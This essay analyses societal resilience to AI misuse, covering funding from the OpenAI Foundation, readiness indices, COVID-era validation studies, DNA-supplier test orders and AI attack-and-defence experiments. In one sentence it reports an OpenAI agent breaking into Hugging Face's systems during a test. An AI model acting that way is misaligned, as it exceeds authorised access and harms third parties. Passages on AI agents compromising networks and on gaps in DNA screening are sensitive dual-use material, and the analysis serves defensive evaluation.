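The Foundation has so far spent only a small part of the $25 billion. Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, wrote in 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, about 0.5% of the total. For health, the Foundation announced $100 million in April and, in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), more than $125 million in additional funding in September. Across all its programmes, it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*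 (2026) reports that the Foundation approved commitments of $1 billion and paid out several hundred million in the eight months before December 2026. Even if all of that $1 billion counted towards the $25 billion, it would be 4% of the total.

The Foundation can probably afford the rest, but its wealth depends on OpenAI's value. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of its stake at the end of 2025. If AI misuse caused a crisis that also lowered OpenAI's share price, the Foundation might have less to give when society's need for funding rose.

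In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* separately announced $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships for organisations that protect essential services. OpenAI sets the price of the models and therefore the stated value of the discount, so this isn't comparable to $1 billion in grants. A utility with no security staff may also need a technician more than a model. Two months earlier, during a test, one of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident increased scrutiny of the company's safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

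### Does resilience shift responsibility away from developers?

Simons and colleagues warn that technology companies have used the word "resilience" to promote their philanthropy and oppose regulation. They note that critics might object that this usage makes the spread of risky technology seem inevitable and leaves everyone else to adjust. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) comes close to fitting this objection. It compares the present with Churchill's call to action in the Second World War and assigns every individual a duty to boost resilience, although it also calls for action from governments and companies.

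The objection has some force when the developer earns the revenue and a hospital pays for the extra security. Funding by developers only partly answers it, because the donor can choose defences that suit its business. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. This overlap is a reason for governments not to let developers decide which defences a country gets, though it doesn't show that any grant was biased.

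Supporters of resilience can reply that the hospital needs its backups no matter who is at fault for an attack. Criminals attacked hospitals before they had AI, and they can now use open-weight models that no developer controls. Delaying the backups until a court assigns blame would only hurt patients.

The reply is convincing about the need for defences, but it doesn't settle who should pay. A country can build them immediately and recover part of the cost from developers later. The United States has long handled oil spills in a similar way. A public fund, financed partly by a tax on each barrel of oil, pays for urgent clean-up and then tries to recover the cost from whoever caused the spill. A levy on AI developers could work the same way, and nobody would have to prove which model an attacker used. It would miss people who release open-weight models without earning money from them, and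 a badly designed levy could burden small developers that add little risk.

Zaremba's own historical examples also support duties on suppliers. He describes how electricity became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and electrical codes. Many of these measures put requirements on the people who made and installed the equipment, rather than on the households that used it.

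### Countries with little capacity

Estonia is small, but it has skilled officials, reliable electricity and wealthy allies, which many countries lack. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* warns of an "institutional mirage", in which a country appears to govern AI well on paper but lacks the staff and infrastructure to enforce its rules. If such a country copied the Estonian plan into law, it might end up with required audits that nobody carries out and a regulator that can't tell whether a system is safe.

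In November 2022, a cyberattack knocked out government email and websites for weeks in Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 300,000 people. Officials resorted to private email accounts and paper, and Australia sent specialists. Costa Rica, a larger and richer country, declared a national emergency after ransomware attacks in 2022, and the United States later promised it $25 million for cybersecurity. Both countries got help from a friendly government after the damage was done. Responding at that point is usually more expensive than preparing beforehand.

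Some of the Estonian measures cost little. A government can list its ten most important functions, practise running them on paper, name the person who takes charge, and tell citizens which radio station or website to trust. Countries in the same region can share a response team, as Raieste and colleagues recommend for rare skills. Those countries need to agree in advance whom the team helps first if an attack hits several of them at once.

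Other defences can protect a country that pays nothing for them. When a software company repairs a flaw and sends the update automatically, a clinic in Vanuatu can get it on the same day as a hospital in Boston. This is a strong reason to spend public money on widely used software. But the clinic still needs equipment recent enough to accept the update, and much of the new help from AI developers goes to other countries first. OpenAI's programme, for example, starts with essential services in the United States and is due to expand abroad later.

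## Can a society's readiness be measured with indicators?

A country can adopt a readiness plan without becoming much readier, so governments need a way to measure whether readiness has improved. They can use indicators, which are measurable facts that stand in for something harder to observe. For example, the share of computers with the latest security patch gives some idea of how well a country would withstand a cyberattack. Researchers proposed a set of indicators for AI risks in 2025. Health experts had published a similar assessment for epidemics in 2019, shortly before COVID-19 tested its scores.

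### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

AI developers estimate risk mostly by testing their models, although the same model can do more damage where defences are weak. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to describe those defences, usually for a whole country. An assessment starts with a named risk, because a country can be well prepared for ransomware and badly prepared for anthrax. The assessors consider how the harm would come about, then choose indicators of three things:

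- **Vulnerability** is the set of background conditions that make a society easier to harm.
- **Coping capacity** is the resources and systems that help it absorb a shock, respond and recover in the immediate aftermath.
- **Adaptive capacity** is the policies and other measures that reduce the risk over the medium to long term.

The prototype covers two risks. The table gives some of its indicators.

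| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people who use the internet, share of businesses attacked | Hospital beds per person, infant mortality, presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Number of security professionals, speed of patching | Stockpiles of medicines, training for first responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Security standards for infrastructure, training of future specialists | Screening of DNA orders, long-term emergency planning |

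The categories overlap. For example, a shortage of hospital beds makes a country both more vulnerable and less able to cope. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society didn't respond at all. That would have separated the two more cleanly, but they decided it would be too hard to measure.

The assessors can get data from official statistics or from questionnaires for officials and experts. Where no direct figure exists, they use a proxy, such as the number of software developers on GitHub instead of the number of security professionals. They can then report a total score or a label such as "high readiness". Gandhi and colleagues don't say how much each indicator should count, and they call their selection "indicative only".

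They ran an exploratory trial of the framework on Australia, using public data. They didn't attempt a total score, and they found the results hard to interpret because they hadn't defined an ideal or collected results for other countries. They concluded that Australia might improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, its screening of chemical and biological purchases, its training for chemical and biological attacks, its government's cybersecurity, and its cyber workforce. The individual entries are more informative than this list because some of them seem to contradict each other.

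| Area | Favourable entry | Unfavourable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Top tier of a United Nations agency's global index | Only 15% of government bodies met the required practices in 2024 |
| Healthcare capacity | 5th in the world in a health security index | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against a rich-country average of 4.6 |
| Oversight of risky biology | 2nd in the world in the same index | No requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale |
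| Trained staff | Full marks for the number of epidemiologists | Two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had trained for chemical or biological attacks in the past year |

The favourable entries all come from international indices, while most of the unfavourable ones are closer to what an attacker would encounter. Among the unfavourable entries, however, the two figures for hospital beds come from different sources and may not count the same things. Other entries are ambiguous. About 31% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had a cyber incident, compared with an average of 20% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This could mean criminals attack Australian firms more often, or that those firms are better at noticing incidents.

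A total score would have added further problems. It would have counted Australia's full marks for communicating risks to the public twice, because they appear under both coping and adaptive capacity. Another entry gives the country's plan for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents a B-minus against a NATO standard. The table attributes this grade to "CLAUDE", apparently the AI model, without explaining how it was decided.

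### A version for companies

In August 2026 Simons and colleagues reversed the question. The original framework was meant to help companies take a society's resilience into account, while the new version assesses how a company's decisions affect that resilience. It applies to companies that deploy AI agents, whether or not they train the underlying models. Its 16 indicators come mostly from expert recommendations published by the University of California, Berkeley:

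- The four vulnerability indicators cover how widely a company deploys agents, how much they can do without approval, whether it presents them as colleagues, and what limits it sets on their use.
- The four coping indicators cover stopping an agent quickly, logging what it does, sending risky decisions to a person, and repairing any harm.
- The eight adaptive indicators cover verifiable identities for agents, public reporting of incidents, rewards for finding flaws, risk thresholds, capability tests, attacks by outside testers, defensive tools for the rest of society, and controls for customers.

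Most of these are controls on the company's own agents, and an attacker can avoid those controls by using a different model. They are therefore system-level safeguards rather than societal readiness. Providing defensive tools is the clearest exception. The framework also covers agents that fail without any attacker, so a company could do well on it while contributing little to society's defences against misuse.

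Simons and colleagues tested this approach on Microsoft. They searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords, then read and interpreted the 142 relevant excerpts. Coverage was strongest where resilience coincided with Microsoft's products, such as security software and identity systems for agents, and weaker where a commitment might cost the company money or invite blame. They found no promise of an emergency shutdown, little disclosure of incidents and no commitment to compensate people harmed by agents.

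The number of excerpts was a poor guide to these findings. Risk thresholds had the most excerpts, 25, but reaching Microsoft's "critical" level triggers further review and mitigations rather than a ban on release. Repairing harm had 15, also among the highest counts, but most of them used "remediation" in the cybersecurity sense of fixing a system.

Public documents are weak evidence of what a company does, because it may keep an emergency shutdown procedure confidential or announce a review process that its staff ignore. Simons and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but assume that a measure missing from Microsoft's documents is less likely to exist than one the documents describe. The results also depend heavily on judgement about how to classify excerpts. Simons and colleagues write that rapid intervention "was not discussed", yet their results table lists two examples of it, including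 software checks that stop an agent's risky actions while it is running. They recommend testing whether independent readers would classify the same excerpts the same way.

### How a pandemic tested the Global Health Security Index

The Australian trial took most of its biological scores from the Global Health Security Index, which, unlike either version of the framework, has been tested by a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the index in late 2019. They scored 195 countries on 140 questions in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, infrastructure and public trust. The average score was about 40 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, followed by the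 United Kingdom with 77.9.

Within months, the United States and the United Kingdom were among the countries worst affected by COVID-19. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 rich and middle-income countries on cases, deaths, testing and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th, while New Zealand, only 35th in the world on the index, came first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that countries with better index scores tended to do worse. The data were rough, however, and included an impossible recovery rate of 124% for New Zealand.

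Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, also found that countries with higher scores reported more deaths per million people (correlation 0.31). This link was no longer significant after they accounted for the share of people aged 65 or over. Each additional percentage point in that share was associated with a 10% higher death rate.

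The early comparisons made the index look worse than it was, partly because rich countries tend to have both high scores and old populations, and partly because well-prepared countries test more people and record more of their deaths. Timing also mattered. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021, when better-prepared countries tended to have lower death rates.

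The most favourable large reanalysis tried to correct for both age and under-reporting. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would be normal, for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

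ratio = excess deaths / Σ (uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the American death rate in age group *i*, and pᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country. If a country had 12,000 excess deaths and American rates would have produced 20,000, its ratio is 0.6.

The correlation between GHS Index scores and excess death rates was 0.11 before correcting for age and −0.39 after. Among countries with similar incomes, a score five points higher was associated with an excess death ratio 0.21 lower, where the worldwide average was 1.79. The GHS Index website reported that the "vast majority" of well-prepared countries had lower death rates than less prepared ones. That overstates the result, because this correlation means that scores account for only about 15% of the variation in death rates between countries. Some members of the research team also worked for NTI, which helps to produce the index.

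The result depends heavily on the source of the excess death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link with the overall score disappeared. *Lancet finally publishes letters shooting down erroneous excess mortality estimates* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, includes the objection that IHME's figures imply implausible jumps or falls in how many people would have died without COVID-19.

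Even researchers who used IHME's data disagreed. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and corrected for age, under-reporting and several other factors. It found no meaningful link between the index and either the share of people infected or the share of infected people who died. Trust was a better predictor, and if trust itself reduces infections, raising people's trust in each other to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented 40% of them.

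A more recent study by Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, calculated excess deaths in 59 countries from each country's own earlier trend rather than using IHME's estimates. Countries with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the link weakened, and in most years was no longer significant, when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately. Advanced economies scored about ten points higher on average, so much of the overall link may reflect wealth and stronger institutions. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect harder to detect, though.

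The index therefore seems to roughly separate strong states from weak ones, but it is a poor way to rank countries of similar wealth. In Ledesma and colleagues' figures, the United States had the highest score but ranked only 41st out of 57 high-income countries on deaths. Scores for American states also predicted deaths poorly. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) compared two preparedness indices with deaths in three periods of 2020. States with higher scores on both indices reported more deaths at first. The only other significant link was between one index and fewer excess deaths in a single later period.

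### Problems with composite scores

**Readiness scores often count plans as abilities.** The United States scored 98.2 for detecting epidemics, the highest in the world. Yet when COVID-19 arrived, official rules delayed testing, so the country couldn't quickly use the laboratories it had, and states adopted different control measures. Australia ranked in the top tier for cybersecurity while most of its government bodies didn't meet the required practices, which suggests a similar gap between policy and performance.

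**An average can hide a serious weakness.** Suppose that recovering from a ransomware attack takes four steps: noticing the intrusion, getting permission to shut systems down, finding skilled staff and restoring the backups. One hypothetical country has a 90% chance of managing each of the first three but only a 10% chance of restoring its backups. Another has a 60% chance at every step. The table compares the two countries when all four steps are needed, and when the four are instead alternative defences, any one of which can stop an attack. In both cases, the four are assumed to succeed or fail independently.

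| | Average score | Chance of success if all four must work | Chance of success if one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with bad backups | 70 | 7% | 99.9% |
| Country with even scores | 60 | 13% | 97% |

When recovery needs every step to work, the country with the higher average is only a little more than half as likely to recover as the other. When one defence is enough, that country's weak point hardly matters. The average is the same in both cases, so assessors need to know how the defences depend on each other before they combine the scores. At the least, they should publish the lowest score next to the average.

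**Nobody has shown that the weights are right.** If the 2019 index had consisted only of the risk environment category, the United States would have fallen from first place to 19th and Luxembourg would have risen from 67th to fourth. That category had a correlation of −0.59 with Ledesma and colleagues' death ratio, compared with −0.39 for the whole index, and one item within it, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60. Giving these measures more weight would improve the fit to COVID-19, but the best weights could be different for the next epidemic, which might mainly kill children or spread through food. There isn't yet a comparable set of outcomes for AI misuse.

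**The data go out of date.** Gandhi and colleagues had trouble finding recent figures. Their evidence on military training for chemical and biological attacks came from a 2019 article, which reported that the relevant health course hadn't run since 2012. The number of hospital beds in a country changes slowly, so an old figure may still be useful. But open-weight models trail the best models by a year at most, so a two-year-old cybersecurity score describes defences against much weaker attackers.

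**Scores can become targets.** Writing an emergency plan costs less than training people to carry it out, but each may earn the same points. Simons and colleagues publish their keywords, so a company could get more matches by writing more about "kill switches" and "incident response". The temptation would grow if the scores had consequences. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers might use a country's score to decide how strictly a model should refuse requests there. Governments and companies that want fewer restrictions would then have a reason to inflate the score. Such a rule would also not account for attackers who use a model in a well-defended country to attack a poorly defended one.

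### What are indicators still good for?

*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) argues that preparedness indices are meant to identify missing capacities, not to predict deaths. A good response requires these capacities, but it also depends on leaders using them well and the public cooperating. Governments can't hold each other to account for trust or good leadership the way they can for laboratories.

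This is a reasonable defence of using individual indicators to find gaps. If a country has no rule on screening synthetic DNA, its government can introduce one without knowing how many points it adds to an index score. But the claim that a capacity is necessary needs evidence too. New Zealand ranked 107th in the world for detection in 2019, with a score of 36.7, and then did better than every other country in Abbey and colleagues' comparison. Either the detection score missed something important, or a country could do without some of what it measured. New Zealand could also close its borders more easily than most countries. A briefing by PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, supports the index as a predictor only for places that aren't islands.

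Indicators are also useful for following one country over time, because many of the differences that distort international comparisons, such as the population's age and methods of counting deaths, change little from year to year. Australia could check annually whether more than 15% of its government bodies meet the required cybersecurity practices. But the definition has to stay the same. The United States had the highest score in both the 2019 and 2021 editions of the health security index, but its score fell from 83.5 to 75.9. The number of indicators rose from 34 to 37 between the two editions, so the lower score doesn't show that the country became less prepared.

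To validate an indicator, researchers should first check that different assessors give the same score from the same evidence. They should then state in advance which harm the indicator is supposed to predict, and test whether it does. Severe attacks are too rare for such a test, but ransomware and fraud are common enough. For example, researchers could score several hundred hospitals on their backups and later compare how many days of treatment each one lost to attacks. They could also check whether the scores agree with the results of drills and other direct tests.

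Simons and colleagues propose a similar study of companies, to test whether those that cover more of the indicators have fewer or less severe incidents with AI agents. This study could have the same problem as the early COVID-19 studies, because companies that are open about their safeguards may also be open about their failures, and would then look worse than companies that hide both. Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing outcomes that don't depend on what the organisation reports, such as the hours a public service was unavailable.

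## How can one test whether a particular defence is working?

Shah and colleagues want severe harm to keep requiring substantial resources and capabilities even when attackers have AI. People can test a single defence against that aim by measuring how much more time, money or skill an attacker with current AI needs to cause a given harm when the defence is in place.

Suppose testers try to encrypt the patient records on a copy of a hospital's network. The defence divides the network into sealed-off parts and requires a second proof of identity at every login. The numbers in this example are invented.

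| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Testers without AI | 20 days | 60 days |
| Testers with current AI | 2 days | 6 days |

The defence triples the attacker's effort in both rows, so it clearly helps. But attackers using AI can break into the defended network in less than a third of the time it took to break into the undefended one without AI. Evaluators therefore need both the ratio, which measures the defence's contribution, and the number of days, which indicates whether the attack is still difficult. Testers with no AI, or only last year's model, might get the ratio right and still make the hospital look much safer than it is.

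If some testers never get in, an average time is meaningless, and it is better to report how many succeed within a fixed period, such as ten days. Other defences, such as offline backups, lower the damage term in the uplift formula without slowing attackers, so the relevant measure is how many days of treatment the hospital loses.

### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory, testers can repeat the same attack with and without the defence and compare the results directly. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) did this on simulated computer networks. An AI agent first attacked the networks unopposed, then faced AI defenders that closed weak points and responded to the intruder. Depending on the network, the attacker reached 41% to 100% of its targets without defenders and 0% to 55% with them. On one business network, the defender slowed the attack threefold and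 reduced the number of machines the attacker took over by 45%.

Most of the researchers work for two companies that sell security AI and simulated networks. The time limit may also have helped the defenders. On some networks, each session lasted an hour, so an attack that needed two hours counted as a failure, whereas a real intruder can come back the next day.

The result also depends on what counts as success. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) analyses 15-minute contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computers. In the 46 cases it covers, defenders succeeded 54% of the time when they only had to repair a flaw, 24% when they also had to keep the computer's services available, and 15% when they had to prevent every attack as well. The strictest measure is closest to what a hospital needs, because a hospital has to keep intruders out without losing access to patient records.

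Someone has to test real organisations without warning to find out whether they will install the defence correctly and keep it running, because a laboratory test can't show this.

### Unannounced tests of DNA suppliers

In October 2023, researchers at MIT placed test orders with 38 DNA suppliers for genetic material from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus and the toxin ricin. The commentary site Genetic Literacy Project (2024) reports that 36 shipped influenza material. Only one recognised a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

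The 36 suppliers that shipped the material included 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen orders voluntarily. That is 92% of the members, compared with 96% of the other suppliers. Counting the suppliers that say they screen would have greatly overstated how well they were protecting people.

Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) published a peer-reviewed account of the test in *Nature Communications*. They point out that American rules didn't require suppliers to restrict what the researchers had ordered. The result is evidence of a gap in the law as well as of weak screening. Nearly all the suppliers failed to meet the standard Esvelt recommends in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, which is to ship hazardous sequences only to legitimate researchers whose work a biosafety authority has approved.

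In a statement quoted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC), the researchers refer to screening as suppliers practised it in October 2023. That was before the American rules of 2024 and 2026, so the figure is a baseline for judging those rules and doesn't describe screening today.

Others have since repeated the exercise. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a research consortium's plan to run tests in 2024 and 2025 and produce an anonymised report for briefing officials and industry. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay for an American think tank, mentions three unpublished studies, including one with EBRC, and reports that they confirmed screening was still inadequate. Its writers work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects and supported the EBRC tests.

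Their reasons for keeping the studies private are that the results could reveal specific weaknesses and help attackers identify the suppliers that don't screen. Those are good reasons to withhold names and methods. But without even an overall figure, the public can't tell whether suppliers have improved on 36 failures out of 38. Publishing the date of each round and the share of orders that suppliers stopped would give attackers little help.

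### Why average protection can mislead

Suppose eight of ten suppliers screen their orders, and each stops 95% of dangerous ones. A buyer who sends one dangerous order to a randomly chosen supplier will fail 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.95).

A buyer who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. If they try each supplier once, in random order, the chance that every order has failed is 56% after two orders, 40% after three and 17% after five. By the ninth order it is zero, because the buyer must have reached at least one of the two suppliers that don't screen.

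Suppliers can interrupt a buyer's search by sharing refusals with the police or each other. In the table, protection is the chance that the buyer never gets the material. The last column assumes that after each refusal, the police or other suppliers have a 50% chance of stopping the buyer before the next order.

| Suppliers that screen | Protection against one random order | Protection if the buyer tries all ten | The same, if suppliers share refusals |
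|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 19% | 0% | 10% |
| 5 of 10 | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| 8 of 10 | 76% | 0% | 59% |
| 10 of 10 | 95% | 60% | 90% |

With eight suppliers screening, sharing refusals could at best achieve the average of 76%, and only if the first refusal always ended the search. Someone also has to act on the warning. A supplier that doesn't check its orders may not check a list of suspicious customers either, so the police might have to find the buyer. A buyer who already knows which two suppliers don't screen can order from them directly, in which case there is no refusal to share.

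IFP describes a more detailed model, in which a buyer may lose their nerve, choose a supplier, get caught or try again. In this model, raising the share of suppliers who screen from 10% to 20% adds almost no protection, but protection rises quickly once the share passes 50–60%. The essay uses this result to reject the view that a single careless supplier makes all the others' screening useless. The invented example supports that conclusion only when refusals have consequences. When they have none, a persistent buyer can succeed with only one or two careless suppliers, as the third column shows. How often the police would catch such a buyer is an assumption in both models.

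Estimates of screening coverage also depend on which suppliers are counted. IFP puts the number of gene-length DNA suppliers at roughly 200 worldwide, while *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) uses a map of more than 700 DNA suppliers. Only a small fraction of the suppliers on that map have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the others may screen without advertising it. A claim of 80% coverage could therefore mean very different things, depending on which products it includes and whether anyone has checked.

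### Drills

Drills can show how people make decisions in a crisis that hasn't happened yet, whereas a test order shows what a supplier does on an ordinary day. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the officials could no longer contain the problem by putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer.

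The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. National agencies had no assessment of how exposed power grids and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They also depended on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. The officials thought specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk would be more useful than broad public warnings.

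These findings are useful because governments can fix some of the problems cheaply, for example by agreeing on a threshold. They could then repeat the exercise and measure whether officials reach their first decision sooner. But nobody attacked a real computer, so the exercises provide no evidence that any technical defence would hold. The participants also knew it was an exercise.

People can also learn the right answers to a fixed script. The US Army tried to avoid this in an April 2026 tabletop exercise with executives from 14 technology companies. According to Breaking Defense, the imaginary enemy used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences.

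### Field experiments and before-and-after data

In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets the defence, which gives them the comparison group that drills rarely include. The trial at UC San Diego Health used this design and found that phishing training reduced clicks by less than two percentage points. The same design would be unethical for many severe harms, because researchers cannot deliberately leave half a city unprotected against a real epidemic.

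Researchers can still experiment on harmless parts of an attack. In a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, 153 people with no background in biology did laboratory work for eight weeks, some with access to AI models and some without. IFP, whose writers' organisation helped fund the trial, reports that mid-2025 models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus. But the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and the result doesn't cover newer models.

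The trial measured what AI adds for an attacker but did not vary the defences. A future trial could also measure the effect of a defence by randomly assigning half of each group to work under it, again with harmless materials. This would provide real data for all four cells of the hospital table.

When random assignment isn't possible, researchers can compare harm before and after a defence is introduced. The IFP essay gives the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that American police used to find stolen cars in the 1980s and 1990s. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it. Thieves couldn't tell which cars were protected, so the transmitter may have deterred them from stealing unprotected cars too.

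Comparing cars with and without LoJack in the same city would have missed this effect, because both groups became safer. With a visible steering lock, the same comparison would overstate the lock's benefit to the city if thieves simply steal the next car instead. Researchers should therefore compare whole cities, including some that didn't adopt the defence. Even then, a new police chief or a stronger economy might explain a fall in thefts, just as any of several measures might explain Australia's lower scam losses.

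### Performance in real incidents

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect company networks, in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* explains that the devices' management pages were open to the internet and protected by weak passwords with no second proof of identity, so the attacker didn't need a software flaw.

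The attacker had carelessly left plans and notes on a public server, which allowed Amazon's investigators to study the failures too. Many attempts failed because the owners had installed patches or closed the relevant connections. The notes described one victim's important systems as "well-protected". When the attacker met stronger defences, they usually moved on to easier targets.

This is better evidence than most incident reports provide, because investigators normally see only the attacks that succeeded. Ordinary security measures still stopped an attacker with limited skills and the AI of early 2026, but it's unclear how often, because the report doesn't give the number of well-defended networks the attacker tried. A more skilled attacker might have persisted.

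### Measuring speed with the 7-1-7 target

Incidents provide more information when people record them all in the same way. Health authorities in many countries record outbreaks this way using the 7-1-7 target, developed by the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives. The target allows seven days from the first case for detection, one day from detection for notification, and seven days from notification for the early response (Global Health NOW, 2026).

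Devpolicy Blog's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge* explains that earlier frameworks measured whether a country had capacities such as laboratories, whereas the target measures how quickly it dealt with its last outbreak. This avoids one of the problems with country scores. By 2024–25, more than 90 countries were using or testing the target.

The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) summarises studies of more than 1,600 outbreaks, most in Thailand. None of the five countries met the 7-1-7 target every time. Thailand met the notification target in 95% of outbreaks of dangerous communicable diseases and the response target in 99%, but it never met the full target for outbreaks in hotels. Zambia met the full target in 60% of cholera outbreaks but only 33% of those involving mpox or unfamiliar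 hazards. Zambia's figures cover only 35 outbreaks, but the gap is worrying because a deliberate attack could involve a disease that local doctors have never seen.

Timing each stage separately also helps to find the cause of a delay. In four of the five countries, patients often sought care late, which a better laboratory wouldn't solve. But the figures leave out any outbreak that nobody detected, and completing the first response actions on time doesn't guarantee that the disease stops spreading.

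Similar clocks could measure defences against cyberattacks and fraud. The outbreak row gives the existing target, and the others suggest what to time.

| | Clock starts | Detection | Notification | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | First case | Within 7 days | Within 1 day | Early actions complete within 7 days |
| Cyberattack | Intruder first gets in | Staff notice the intrusion | The national response team and similar organisations get a usable warning | Staff remove the intruder and restore essential services |
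| Fraud | First victim of a campaign pays | A bank or victim recognises the scam | The receiving bank and other banks get the account details | Banks freeze the remaining money and block further payments |

Seven days would be far too long for most cyberattacks. The attacking agent in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests captured every target on one practice network in 77 minutes. The 24-hour reporting deadlines in European law may therefore be short enough to warn other organisations but too long to protect the first victim. Governments could set the detection limit by measuring how long testers using current AI take to reach something important, such as the backups, and requiring staff to detect them in less time than that.

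All three timings matter. In another of these tests, a small AI defender noticed the intruder ten times faster than a stronger model had. But it then made serious mistakes, such as locking itself out, and the attacker gained control of 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

### When the usual evidence fails

A quiet period is weak evidence that a defence against rare catastrophes works. Suppose a certain kind of attack has a 2% chance of succeeding each year, and a new defence halves that to 1%. The chance of a decade without a successful attack rises from 82% to 90%, so ten quiet years are likely with or without the defence. Evaluators have to test the individual steps instead, for example by measuring how many dangerous orders suppliers refuse or how soon laboratories detect a harmless test sample.

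The same problem arises when a supplier goes a year without finding a dangerous order. Perhaps nobody wanted to place one, perhaps the screening deterred those who did, or perhaps the supplier missed every dangerous order it received. Planted test orders can help rule out the last explanation. If the supplier catches 19 of 20, it probably hasn't missed many similar orders from real attackers.

Health organisations also document threats that people stopped early. Resolve to Save Lives' *Epidemics That Didn't Happen* describes outbreaks of this kind, partly to make successful prevention visible. Such cases can explain how a response worked, but an organisation that promotes a target has an incentive to choose cases that make the target look good. Some of the outbreaks might also have ended without much help. A complete register of detected outbreaks, including those that spread, would be stronger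 evidence.

A defence can look far more effective than it is if attackers switch to unprotected targets. In a hypothetical example, 100 hospitals are split into two equal groups, and each group suffers 20 attacks a year. One group installs a new defence. Attacks on that group fall to five, but attacks on the other rise to 32. The protected group now suffers 84% fewer attacks than the unprotected one, but the total has fallen only from 40 to 37, or about 8%.

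The attacker may even switch to a different kind of target. *Red Kraken*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a war game about Taiwan in which an AI agent was the attacker. While the American side defended a wide range of systems, the agent attacked undefended logistics software and corrupted the data used to schedule cargo. An evaluation that counted only attacks on the defended systems would have recorded the defence as a success.

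Some defences stop working as AI improves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated network with strong security and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two newer models had succeeded in every completed run without human help. In April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

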